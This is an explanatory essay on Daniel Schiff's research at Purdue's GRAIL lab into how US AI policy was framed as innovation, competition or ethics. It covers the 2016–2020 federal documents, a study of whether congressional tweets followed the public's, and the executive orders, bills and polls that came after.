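# Research at Purdue's GRAIL lab on how AI became a US policy issue

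## The question and the ideas behind the research

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studies how artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of US government policy. He starts by asking who decides what kind of problem a new technology poses when a government first takes it up. The answer is far from obvious for AI, because the same systems can raise productivity, serve an army and treat people unfairly. Schiff's research covers roughly 2016 to 2022, when few countries had passed laws on AI and officials, companies, researchers and campaigners were still arguing over the purpose of such laws.

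Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the stage of policymaking in which policy actors compete over which problems and solutions government will take up. Most issues never get any further. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution, explains that governments have limited attention and resources, and far more problems than they can handle. Proposals that fail at this stage are easy to miss because they never come to a vote.

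### Issue frames

An issue frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some aspects and so favours some solutions over others. Schiff (2024) uses three frames for AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, productivity and new industry. The competition frame presents it as a contest between nations, above all the United States and China, with economic and military stakes. Schiff called this frame "geopolitics" in an earlier study of federal documents. The ethics frame focuses on AI's effects on people and society, such as bias, loss of privacy or harm to rights.

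One example is facial recognition, software that compares a picture of a face with a database of known faces. Someone who uses the innovation frame will describe it as a promising product that could save police and airports a lot of work. This frame usually goes with policies that increase supply, such as research funding, training for engineers, and closer work between universities, companies and government. For facial recognition, that might mean public money for better matching software and easier access to the photographs developers need. In the competition frame, the same software is a technology in which the United States could fall behind China, and the natural responses are military research and controls on exports and investment.

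The ethics frame might instead start with a case like that of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions his arrest as a story about AI's social effects. A legislator who starts with his case may want tests of whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, a rule against arrests based on a match alone, or a ban on police use. These descriptions of the software are all true, so learning more about how it works would not tell a legislature which policy to choose.

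Framing can also follow political lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites research finding that left-leaning news outlets were more likely to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets more often promoted its security benefits and warned of abuses by authoritarian governments abroad.

Frames also affect who gets a hearing. Schiff draws on two older ideas from political science. In 1986, William Gormley used the term "board room politics" for the way officials and industry tend to settle complex subjects among themselves when the public hardly follows them. Theodore Lowi had argued in 1964 that presenting a controversy as a question of who gains and who loses can draw more people into it. Engineers are the people to ask if facial recognition is a question of matching accuracy, but civil rights groups and Williams also have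 a claim to be heard if it is a question of who gets wrongly arrested.

### The Multiple Streams Framework

Schiff uses the Multiple Streams Framework to explain how an issue moves from debate onto the policy agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the framework in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon, who had studied health and transport policy in Washington, built on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In 1972 they described organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move about independently of one another. These organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". This reverses the usual picture, in which someone notices a problem and then looks for a remedy.

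In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) list the assumptions behind Kingdon's theory: people can frame any policy problem in many ways, few problems reach the top of the agenda, information is hard to gather and easy to manipulate, and policymakers often have to choose before they know what they want. Kingdon argued that under these conditions, three streams of activity run more or less independently.

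The problem stream concerns how some bad conditions in society come to be seen as problems that government should address, while many others never do. People cite measures called indicators, such as the error rates of facial recognition software, to show that a problem exists or is growing. Focusing events, which draw sudden attention to a condition, and reports on how existing programmes are working also help a condition gain recognition as a problem.

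Scholars differ on what counts as a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who has written most about the idea, reserves the term for events that are sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, uses a broader definition that also includes technical feats, such as a program's victory over a human champion at Go. Under Birkland's definition, most AI focusing events would be accidents and scandals, the kind that supports the ethics frame. With the broader definition, a researcher can ask whether policymakers pay more attention to harms or to technical feats.

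Signé reports Birkland's finding that the effect of an event depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions. Kingdon compared their ideas to a "primeval soup", in which one person proposes something, others modify it or combine it with something familiar, and over the years a few versions become respectable. He called this slow process softening. To survive it, a proposal has to pass certain tests, including cost. Two others, technical feasibility and value acceptability, matter a great deal in Schiff's work. A proposal is technically feasible if people believe it can be done, and its values are acceptable if it fits what policymakers and the specialists around them regard as proper. A requirement to measure the error rates of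 facial recognition for different groups would probably pass both tests. A complete ban on police use is simple enough to carry out, but it could easily fail on values in a legislature that trusts its police and likes new tools.

The political stream consists of the national mood, the activity of interest groups, and who holds office. It determines whether policymakers have the motive and the power to act. An election can change it overnight, even if the problem and the available solutions stay the same.

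An issue reaches the agenda when someone joins the three streams, which is possible only during a policy window, a limited period when conditions are right. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that this often fails because attention shifts to another problem before anyone has worked out a solution to the last one, and most windows close before anyone can use them. Solutions therefore have to exist before a problem gets attention.

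In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define policy entrepreneurs as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Schiff also applies the idea to organisations, such as think tanks. Policy entrepreneurs usually have a favourite solution already and wait for a problem to attach it to. For example, a group that has long wanted limits on police databases might, after a wrongful arrest, present those limits as the answer to faulty facial recognition. Kingdon did not think policy entrepreneurs could create their own opportunities, and likened them to surfers waiting for a big wave. That may no longer be right for AI. Signé cites recent work by Khanal and colleagues, who argue that the largest technology companies have less need to wait because they can influence all three streams at once, through lobbying, research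 funding and their control of digital infrastructure.

The framework is popular and much criticised. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, most often to health, governance and the environment. Cairney and Jones think it is popular partly because it is easy to use. A researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study without a detailed codebook or hypotheses. Schiff answers part of this criticism by building a codebook and counting how often events, indicators, problems and solutions appear in government texts. But he uses only some elements of the framework, and a count of mentions is not enough by itself to establish that an event opened a policy window.

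### Two paradigms of technology policy

The Multiple Streams Framework explains how issues reach an agenda, but not which kinds of issues are more likely to reach it. To address that question, Schiff draws on a debate about the purpose of technology policy and on two paradigms. By a paradigm, he means a shared set of goals, ideas about what the problems are, preferred policy instruments and vocabulary.

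In the traditional paradigm, experts lead and the aims are economic growth and national strength. Governments pay for research, expand education in science and engineering, support small companies and regional clusters, and restrict some exports and investments. They largely assume that innovation is good.

The transformative paradigm grew out of dissatisfaction that decades of such policy had not solved problems like inequality and climate change. Its supporters want technology policy to aim at social goals, and they want the public and civil society to take part in decisions alongside companies, academics and officials. They also accept that an innovation can do harm and may call for precaution. Schiff uses "transformative" as a convenient label for several movements, including mission-oriented innovation policy and responsible innovation. Much of their writing is about how technology policy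 should work, and he wants to know whether governments have actually changed.

From the two paradigms he derives rival predictions about what a researcher should find in US AI policy. He calls them provisional.

| | If the traditional paradigm holds | If the transformative paradigm has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Events and indicators | Policymakers cite economic measures and foreign competition, mostly of interest to experts | Policymakers cite social and ethical harms that the public knows and worries about |
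| Problems, solutions and frames | Officials seek growth and competitiveness through research and technical education, and favour innovation by default | Officials seek to reduce inequality and serve vulnerable groups, and treat innovation with more caution |
| Experts and the public | Experts shape the agenda, and officials call for more of them | Members of the public shape the agenda, and officials seek wide participation and attend to public opinion |

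The rows can vary independently. A government could adopt social goals and still leave every decision to specialists, or consult the public and hear mostly about jobs. Schiff thinks the best evidence of a real paradigm change is policymakers paying attention to social and ethical concerns in response to the public.

### Why AI is a strong test

Schiff calls AI "a strong critical test" of whether technology policy is changing because he considers the conditions for change unusually good. Economic, social and ethical goals compete openly in debates about AI, and governments, companies, academics and campaigners have all called for the public to take part. If a shift toward the transformative paradigm is likely anywhere in technology policy, it should appear in AI policy.

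More people are asking for the shift in AI than in fields such as semiconductors or biotechnology. If the shift can't be found in AI, that would be a reason to doubt that it is happening in technology policy generally. Finding it in AI would prove much less about the other fields.

Even a finding that ethics counts for little in AI policy would be hard to generalize, because the old paradigm is also strong in AI. Schiff notes that economic and security concerns usually rank high among the public's priorities, and that the people who speak for them have better access to government than civil society groups do. He also cites evidence that AI has drawn more ethical scrutiny than biotechnology or nuclear technology did in their early years, and it is hard to say which consideration matters more. A negative result might reflect a lack of change in technology policy as a whole, or it might mean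 that governments see too much money and military power in AI in particular. The United States also has a reputation for putting innovation first, at least compared with the European Union, so a negative result there would not settle the matter for Europe.

### Where the research comes from

The project began with *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech that combined federal documents, media and social media texts, and an experiment on state legislators. Schiff joined Purdue's political science department the same year. He and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, also a political scientist there, direct GRAIL. According to Purdue University's *The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL)*, faculty, students and outside partners work together at the lab on how AI and similar technologies affect society and how to govern them.

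Four studies carry the argument, and each rests on a different kind of evidence:

- Schiff's document study (2023) is a content analysis of 63 AI policy documents that the federal government selected as strategically important, all from 2016 to 2020.
- Schiff's study of public influence (2024) is a statistical analysis of how attention to AI moved over time, from 2017 to 2019, in Twitter messages by the public and by members of Congress and in *New York Times* articles.
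- *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Schiff and Schiff, is a field experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021.
- Jacobson and colleagues' study of polarization (2026) joins a survey of 129 state legislators, from late 2021 and early 2022, to four case studies of AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

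## What federal documents said about AI, 2016 to 2020

In 2022 the federal website AI.gov listed the documents that the government considered most important to its AI strategy. Schiff studied 63 of the 66 from 2016 to 2020, leaving out two that hardly discussed AI and one near-duplicate. The 63 include budgets, technical reports, agency strategies, statements of ethical principles and international agreements. They come from bodies such as the White House, the Department of Defense and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for members of Congress. Most were written to work out what AI meant for the issuing body's own area and what the government should do about it.

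### How the coding worked

Schiff read about 2,300 pages and attached labels, called codes, to more than 4,100 paragraphs. A paragraph could have several codes. For example, one saying that the country needed more machine-learning graduates to stay ahead of China might be coded for a workforce problem, education as a solution, and geopolitics, the study's name for the competition frame. He began with codes from earlier research, then added, merged and dropped some as he read. The final codebook has 16 problems, 16 solutions, three frames, seven types of focusing event, seven types of indicator and two groups of people, experts and the public.

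Schiff then sorted most of the codes into three paradigms. Shortages of skilled workers, poor access to data and military threats count as traditional problems. Bias, inequality, human rights and the needs of vulnerable groups count as transformative. Privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and trust count as hybrid. The hybrid topics are standard in AI ethics, but Schiff found that officials usually discussed them as a means to economic or strategic goals and seldom for their effects on people.

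Because the documents vary so much in length, he also normalised the counts, giving each document equal weight. If one document has 90 codes for problems, all of them for bias, and another has ten, one of them for bias, then pooling the codes makes bias 91% of all problems. Normalising averages the shares within each document, 100% and 10%, to give 55%. This keeps a long report on a single subject from dominating the results, but it also gives a document with one code as much weight as a document with ninety. That could matter for focusing events, of which he found only 274 mentions, though he reports that raw and normalised figures give much the same results.

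### Which frame came first

Nearly all the documents contain both the innovation frame and the ethics frame. They differ much more in which frame appears most often.

| Frame | Documents in which it appears | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the remaining seven documents, no single frame was the most prominent. All three frames appeared together in 36 documents, so geopolitics almost never came up without the other two.

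Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and much less in detailed recommendations. It often came near the bottom of lists of priorities, or was listed as something agencies still had to "understand". Even officials who took ethics seriously often valued it as a means to something else, usually the adoption of AI. The Department of Commerce warned in August 2020 that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The G20 governments wrote in June 2019 that winning public trust "is essential for enabling the benefits of the global digital economy". Schiff describes this as the absorption of ethics into innovation goals, the study's central finding.

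The reason officials give for caring about bias affects what would count as solving it. If bias matters because it makes people suspicious, a good publicity campaign might be enough. But preventing wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams would require police to use better software or use it less. The Department of Homeland Security came close to the first view in December 2020, when it wrote that public trust could protect it against "reputational impacts to the Department".

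Ethical concerns could also support the framing of AI as a competition between countries. In November 2020, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress should follow military AI in rival countries because those countries might have "fewer moral, legal, or ethical qualms" about developing it.

Some of the strongest statements on ethics came from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The Air Force wrote in 2019 that "artificial intelligence is not the solution to every problem" and that it had to weigh adopting AI against its ethical and legal obligations. Schiff also thinks the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration constructively combined innovation with safety, privacy and access.

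### Events, problems and solutions

About 96% of the focusing events in the documents are traditional, such as technical advances, AI victories over human players at chess and Go, and military developments abroad. Forty documents cite at least one traditional event, while only ten cite a scandal, disaster or protest. By 2020 the press had reported on harm from AI, including biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but very few of these cases appear in the documents.

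The indicators are less one-sided, at 84% traditional. Schiff points out that most international rankings of countries' AI also measure things like data infrastructure, research output and skilled workers, so officials who wanted a figure for harm would have had fewer to choose from. He adds that two catalogues, one of AI incidents and one of protests in the technology industry, hardly appear in the documents. This is weak evidence, because his references for the catalogues date from 2020 and 2021, too late for use in most of the documents.

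The most common problem in the documents is the need to realise AI's benefits, an unusual problem in that the harm comes from using the technology too little. Together with workforce skills, the performance of AI systems and security, it makes up 44% of all the problems. The five transformative problems together make up about 16%. Many officials did mention them, though. Fairness or bias comes up in 41 documents, inequality or inclusion in 28, and human or civil rights in 25, compared with 54 for security. Officials often listed bias as a concern, but few wrote about it at length.

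Four solutions make up 53% of the total: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider adoption; access to data; and training. Hybrid solutions, such as risk assessments, technical standards and reporting requirements, come next. Schiff sees an opportunity for ethics in these hybrid policies because they can serve either paradigm. For instance, a standard for facial recognition might require only high overall accuracy, or it might require similar accuracy for every racial group.

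Public participation fared worst. Experts appear in 57 documents and the public in 46, but only 24 propose public engagement as a solution and only 13 treat public opinion as something to consider. When officials wanted experts involved, they often specified who would take part, in what role and by when. Their plans for the public were mostly to inform it, reassure it and encourage it to adopt AI. "The public" also often included companies that might comment on draft rules. In its 2020 guidance on AI regulation, the White House made public participation one of its main principles and told agencies to allow for it at every stage of rulemaking, but few documents were that detailed.

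### Why ethics rarely became policy

Schiff offers three explanations. Two are tests from the Multiple Streams Framework, value acceptability and technical feasibility.

Some ethical proposals may have gone further than US policymakers would accept. Measures against biased software fit existing attitudes to technology, but strict precautionary regulation and efforts to reduce structural inequality do not. For example, the documents contain many calls to retrain workers, but proposals for a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes were so rare that they were left out of the analysis.

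Problems that engineers think they can fix have an advantage because acting on them seems feasible. Agencies could ask for software that leaks less personal data or has explainable outputs, but they had no comparable way to address inequality. Even where they wanted standards, they weren't sure how to write them. In August 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported broad agreement that ethics should be factored into AI standards, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done".

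The third explanation is that broad ethical goals are most prominent in documents for the whole government and narrow when a single agency takes them up. A road safety regulator knows how to deal with unsafe self-driving cars but lacks the mandate and tools to reduce inequality. Schiff compared government-wide documents with sector-specific ones and found tentative support for this explanation.

I would give the third explanation the most weight, since it at least predicts a difference between two groups of documents.

 

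The argument from values is harder to test, because the main evidence for it is the absence of redistributive proposals, which is also what it is meant to explain. Schiff recommends interviewing the officials who wrote the documents, which could separate the two. He also allows for other causes, such as a lack of skilled policy entrepreneurs or the political strength of those who prefer the traditional approach.

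Schiff allows that turning ethics into engineering, as in the hybrid category, may be a sign of progress. An engineer who encrypts medical records protects patients without writing about their dignity. When privacy becomes a routine software practice, the ethical language disappears, but the practice may still address the ethical concern. Schiff doesn't claim to know whether the traditional paradigm is destroying the transformative agenda or putting part of it into effect.

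### How far the findings hold

Schiff did all the coding himself. He coded some documents a second time and compared the results, which tests his consistency but not whether another reader would have made the same choices. He argues that for qualitative work of this kind, openness about the method, the codebook and the documents may be a better safeguard than a measure of agreement between coders. A second coder would probably not overturn innovation's lead of 40 documents to 12. Coders are more likely to disagree over passages on "trustworthy AI", where they have to decide whether trust is the goal or the means, and the claim about absorption depends heavily on such passages.

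The 16% figure for transformative problems also depends on the hybrid category. Schiff's own definition of AI ethics includes transparency, trust and responsibility among its basic concepts. He assigned each topic as a whole to one category, so a paragraph about privacy counts as hybrid even if its author cared only about the people whose data might leak. Someone who sorted by topic alone would find much more ethics in the same documents. Schiff calls the categories "rough heuristics".

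A more serious limit is that Schiff coded no documents about earlier technologies, so he has no baseline for judging whether technology policy is changing or whether the attention to ethics is unprecedented, as he thinks it may be. The 16% could be a sharp rise or no change at all. He also reports the five years together, although they span the end of Barack Obama's presidency and Donald Trump's first term. The study is therefore good evidence of the balance between the paradigms in those years, but much weaker evidence of a shift from one to the other.

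The documents also come mostly from the executive branch, so they leave out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. Schiff defends the choice by arguing that agencies are probably more neutral than legislators, that they both inform early debates and carry out the resulting policy, and that long reports contain detail that speeches lack. He accepts that agencies may be less inclined than legislators to mention scandals, which could explain part of the 96%.

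The study contains little about extreme risks from AI. Warnings by figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk belong to a code called "expert concerns", which counts as traditional, presumably because experts lead in that paradigm. Warnings that AI could threaten humanity hardly support faster growth, but moving the code would change little because they are almost absent from the documents. Schiff excluded all problems mentioned fewer than 63 times, or less than once per document on average. These included monopoly, misinformation and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Federal officials evidently wrote little about general intelligence in those years, but the study doesn't cover how they presented it when they did.

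### Executive documents since 2023

The titles and stated aims of later presidential orders give some idea of what has lasted. Reading them is much less rigorous than coding every paragraph, and it produces impressions rather than counts.

President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in December 2020, so presidents of both parties used the language of trust, though Biden's title put safety first. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The main title of his July 2025 AI Action Plan is *Winning the Race*. *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes a move from oversight under Biden to deregulation and innovation, including work to secure energy for data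 centres.

The competition frame has since become more prominent. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, as Schiff quotes it, called for advances in technology "while protecting civil liberties, privacy, and American values". A December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also opens with American leadership, but the benefits its first sentence lists are "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". A June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026) has "global AI dominance" among its aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the June order ties security to economic and strategic goals, including protecting American intellectual property.

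The June order would be awkward to code using the 2023 codebook. It includes classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. Testing models this way could be a precaution against serious harm, but security and hostile actors count as traditional problems in the codebook. If a government became far more worried about dangerous AI, its documents might just be coded as more traditional.

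On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The legal definition stays the same for now, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, and agencies don't have to change older documents. Some agencies still use "AI", and "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In December, Trump told reporters that the new term was more accurate, but that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. The new name celebrates technical power, which fits the innovation frame, but many people associate the word with danger.

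On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the aim is to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. This is close to the pattern of 2016 to 2020, since risk reviews and audits are hybrid solutions that company leaders and officials negotiate, while the public's role is to trust the result. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, outside audits are more concrete than most of the ethical commitments in the 63 documents,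 and if the argument about engineering practice holds, they could protect people whatever the motive behind them.

### What the AGORA archive adds

Researchers who want to quantify these impressions can now start from AGORA instead of a list that the government chose. GRAIL and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built AGORA to collect and organise national, state and local AI legislation in the United States, according to Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*. It also includes executive orders, and its entries include a summary, the document's legal status and themes such as risks and applications. Researchers could use it to compare years, branches of government and parties, which the study of 63 documents did not do.

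Researchers using the archive would still need to read the documents closely. The summary of the June 2026 order, for example, is machine-generated, and an editor has not yet reviewed it. A theme such as bias also does not show whether officials saw bias as harming people or hindering sales, so someone would still have to code the reasons they gave. Because Trump renamed AI "super intelligence," a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some federal documents from late 2026 onward, and "super intelligence" in those documents may refer to ordinary software.

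## Whether the public moved Congress, 2017 to 2019

Federal agencies wrote about the public mostly as people to inform and reassure. Members of Congress have more reason to listen, because they need votes. In his 2024 study, Schiff asked whether members paid more attention to AI when the public did, and whether the public had a special influence when the subject was ethics.

He answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Congress seemed to follow the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The data don't support such a firm answer to either question.

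### The messages and the keywords

Schiff collected messages from January 2017 to December 2019. He used about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public. He also found Twitter accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in Congress in those years and searched their tweets for a longer list of terms, including "machine learning", "facial recognition" and "deepfake". Of their roughly 1.1 million tweets, 1,477 were about AI, and fewer than half of the members had written any of those. He added 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention artificial intelligence, mainly as a second measure of the national mood.

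He assigned frames with three lists of keywords, which he calls dictionaries. The innovation list includes "growth", "invest", "business" and "efficient". The ethics list includes "bias", "privacy", "rights" and "harm", and the competition list includes "China", "military", "arms race" and "ahead". A message gets a frame if it contains at least one keyword from that list, and it can have several frames. A tweet warning that China is ahead in facial recognition and that the software threatens privacy would count under both competition and ethics. The lists identify subjects better than attitudes. For example, a tweet predicting that AI will wreck the economy counts as innovation because it contains the word "economy".

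Schiff checked the keyword lists by reading 1,000 random messages from the public and 1,000 from Congress. He reports precision, the share of messages matched to a frame that really had it, and recall, the share of messages with the frame that the keywords caught. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. His F1 scores range from 0.81 to 0.96, which is good for such a simple method. The lowest is for ethics in the public's messages, where precision was 0.96 but recall was only 0.70. The keywords therefore missed three in ten of the public's ethics messages, which mattered most for his second question.

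He did not run this check on the *Times* articles. About 90% of them count as innovation, and a long article can easily contain a word like "change" or "business".

### What Congress talked about

The share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics rose from almost zero at the start of 2017 to about half at the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. The share about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter. In the public's messages, the share about ethics rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, while innovation stayed between 20 and 30% in most weeks.

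Schiff takes Congress's growing attention to ethics as evidence that the subject had gained a major role. By contrast, federal documents from roughly the same years emphasized innovation far more than ethics. But a tweet commits its author to much less than an agency strategy does, and members of Congress sent only 413 tweets with an ethics keyword in three years. The rise also doesn't seem to be a response to the public, whose interest in ethics hardly changed.

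### The main estimate

Two counts that both grow over three years will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. Schiff dealt with this by using a regression with a special treatment of the errors:

yₜ = b₀ + b₁xₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, and xₜ is the number from the public in the same week. The coefficient b₁ is the number of extra congressional tweets associated with each extra public tweet, and eₜ is the error, the part of Congress's count that the public's count doesn't explain. Schiff modelled the errors as a time series using ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). For Congress, this meant using week-to-week changes instead of weekly counts, and letting part of one week's error carry over into the next.

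He reports the effect of a rise of one standard deviation, roughly a typical weekly swing, because one extra tweet among 31,000 a week is too small a change to be interesting. When the public's tweeting rises by that much, Congress sends 1.49 more AI tweets in the same week, which is 22.4% of its weekly average of 6.66.

| Messages about | Extra tweets from Congress | Weekly average | Increase | p-value |
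|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The averages in the table don't match the totals Schiff gives elsewhere in the paper. Dividing the public's total by the roughly 156 weeks in the three years gives 31,382 messages a week, close to the 31,322 in his results. But the same calculation gives 9.5 tweets a week for Congress instead of 6.66, and 37 articles a week for the *Times* instead of 18.56. The public's totals for each frame don't match either. For ethics, the total works out to 1,556 messages a week, compared with 2,205 in the results. The paper doesn't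 explain these differences. Against a base of 9.5, the 1.49 extra tweets would be about a 16% increase.

### Who followed whom

The figures compare tweets from the same week, so they can't show whether the public or Congress moved first. Schiff also ran the model in reverse, and the result was still significant, with a p-value of 0.002. He gives more weight to the effect sizes. A typical rise in Congress's tweeting goes with 2.4% more tweets from the public, while a typical rise in the public's tweeting goes with 22.4% more from Congress. He takes this as a sign that influence ran mostly from the public to Congress.

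That inference is doubtful, because the percentages depend on how much each count varies. Suppose that Congress's weekly count typically varies by 6 tweets and the public's by 3,000, and that the correlation between them is 0.25. In a simple regression, a typical rise in the public's count goes with 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 more tweets from Congress, or about 22% of its average. A typical rise in Congress's count goes with 0.25 × 3,000 = 750 more from the public, or 2.4%. These invented inputs almost reproduce both of Schiff's results, even though the correlation is the same in both directions. Congress's count is small and varies widely relative to its average, which is enough to make its percentage look large.

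Schiff's second model, a vector autoregression, is better suited to the question. It covers the public, Congress and the *Times* together and predicts each one's messages from the previous two weeks of all three. Past messages from the public account for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, and past *Times* articles account for another 4 to 5%. The other two account for hardly any of the variation in the public's messages. Results like these can depend on the order in which the researcher enters the actors, because that order determines which actor is credited with movements within the same week.

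They are also hard to reconcile with another of his checks. When he replaced the public's tweets from the same week with those from one, two or three weeks earlier in the simpler model, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. Schiff expected members of Congress to respond within days, which is reasonable for social media. But if the association appears almost entirely within the same week, an outside event, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, may have prompted both groups to write.

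Schiff thinks few such events would reach either group except through the media or each other. Still, his models leave out focusing events and elections, and he warns that the main results "cannot safely be interpreted causally". He also cites a study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, who found that the general public did not lead Congress. AI may be an exception, but three years of sparse data are weak evidence for that.

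### Whether only economic concerns count

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when it discussed AI in general or its economic side. This conclusion depends on one estimate being statistically significant and another not, which doesn't show that the two differ. The estimates are 0.46 extra tweets for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. The gap of 0.20 could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 0.26. That figure is a rough calculation from the published p-values and treats the estimates as independent.

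The competition estimate is closest to zero, but there were so few tweets that a 20% increase is still within its margin of error.

The best support for Schiff's reading comes from a check on individual members. He looked at the 42 who had tweeted about AI at least ten times, many of them active on AI legislation. A typical rise in the public's innovation messages went with 6.05 more innovation tweets a week from this group. The figure for ethics was 0.73, and here the gap is at the edge of significance by the same rough method. But the sizes are hard to accept, because these 42 members supposedly sent 5.45 more AI tweets when the public's attention rose, while Congress as a whole, including them, sent only 1.10 more. The other members would have had to tweet much less about AI just as the public became interested.

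The choice of hashtag also affects whose messages are counted. Someone angry about a wrongful arrest might write about facial recognition and the police without adding #AI. Schiff's search would miss that message, but would catch the same one from a member of Congress. People who use the hashtag tend to be interested in the technology already, and anyone with a product to sell can use it too. Schiff says that Twitter users are more often male, young, educated and urban than the population, though he adds that people who vote and contact their representatives are also unrepresentative. He suspects that the make-up of the Twitter group explains its preference for innovation.

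*Times* coverage was meant as a second measure of public opinion, alongside the public's tweets. It was associated with 13.1% more AI tweets from Congress. But it had no detectable weekly relationship with the public's tweets, so at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to public opinion.

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about the wider public in those years. It reviews surveys from a database built at GRAIL, with about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. In January 2023, 73% of US adults thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015. Worry about AI was probably common throughout the period Schiff studied, even if users of #AI wrote mostly about its promise. The Twitter data can't show whether Congress ignored the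 ethical concerns of ordinary people or responded to them.

### Congress and the public since then

Members of Congress have moved from tweeting about AI to introducing bills on it. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, who analysed 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024. Ha used software that groups texts by the words they share and found five themes: innovation, government operations and online content, research and education, data governance, and health and human services. Democrats sponsored about 70% of the bills and wrote about AI more positively. Republicans leaned more toward security, defence and reducing risk.

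These themes capture a bill's subject rather than its frame. The software would probably group a medical data bill meant to protect patients with one meant to help companies build products. Ha also worked from summaries of 50 to 100 words, which could easily omit a sponsor's reasons, and he chose the labels for the themes himself. His results are good evidence that Congress's interest had spread across many subjects, but weaker evidence about why.

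Very few AI bills pass, and those that do tend to differ in subject from the bills introduced. Narayanan and Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defence authorization acts and concern national security. Congress passes a defence act every year, which gives provisions on military AI a regular route into law that privacy bills lack. Members continued to introduce bills on a wide range of subjects. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* described proposals to use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud, protect minors from chatbots, and label AI-generated content.

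The public has become more worried about AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The questions differ, so the figures don't form a single trend.

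An October 2026 poll comes close to asking people to rank Schiff's frames. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, saying China might gain an advantage.

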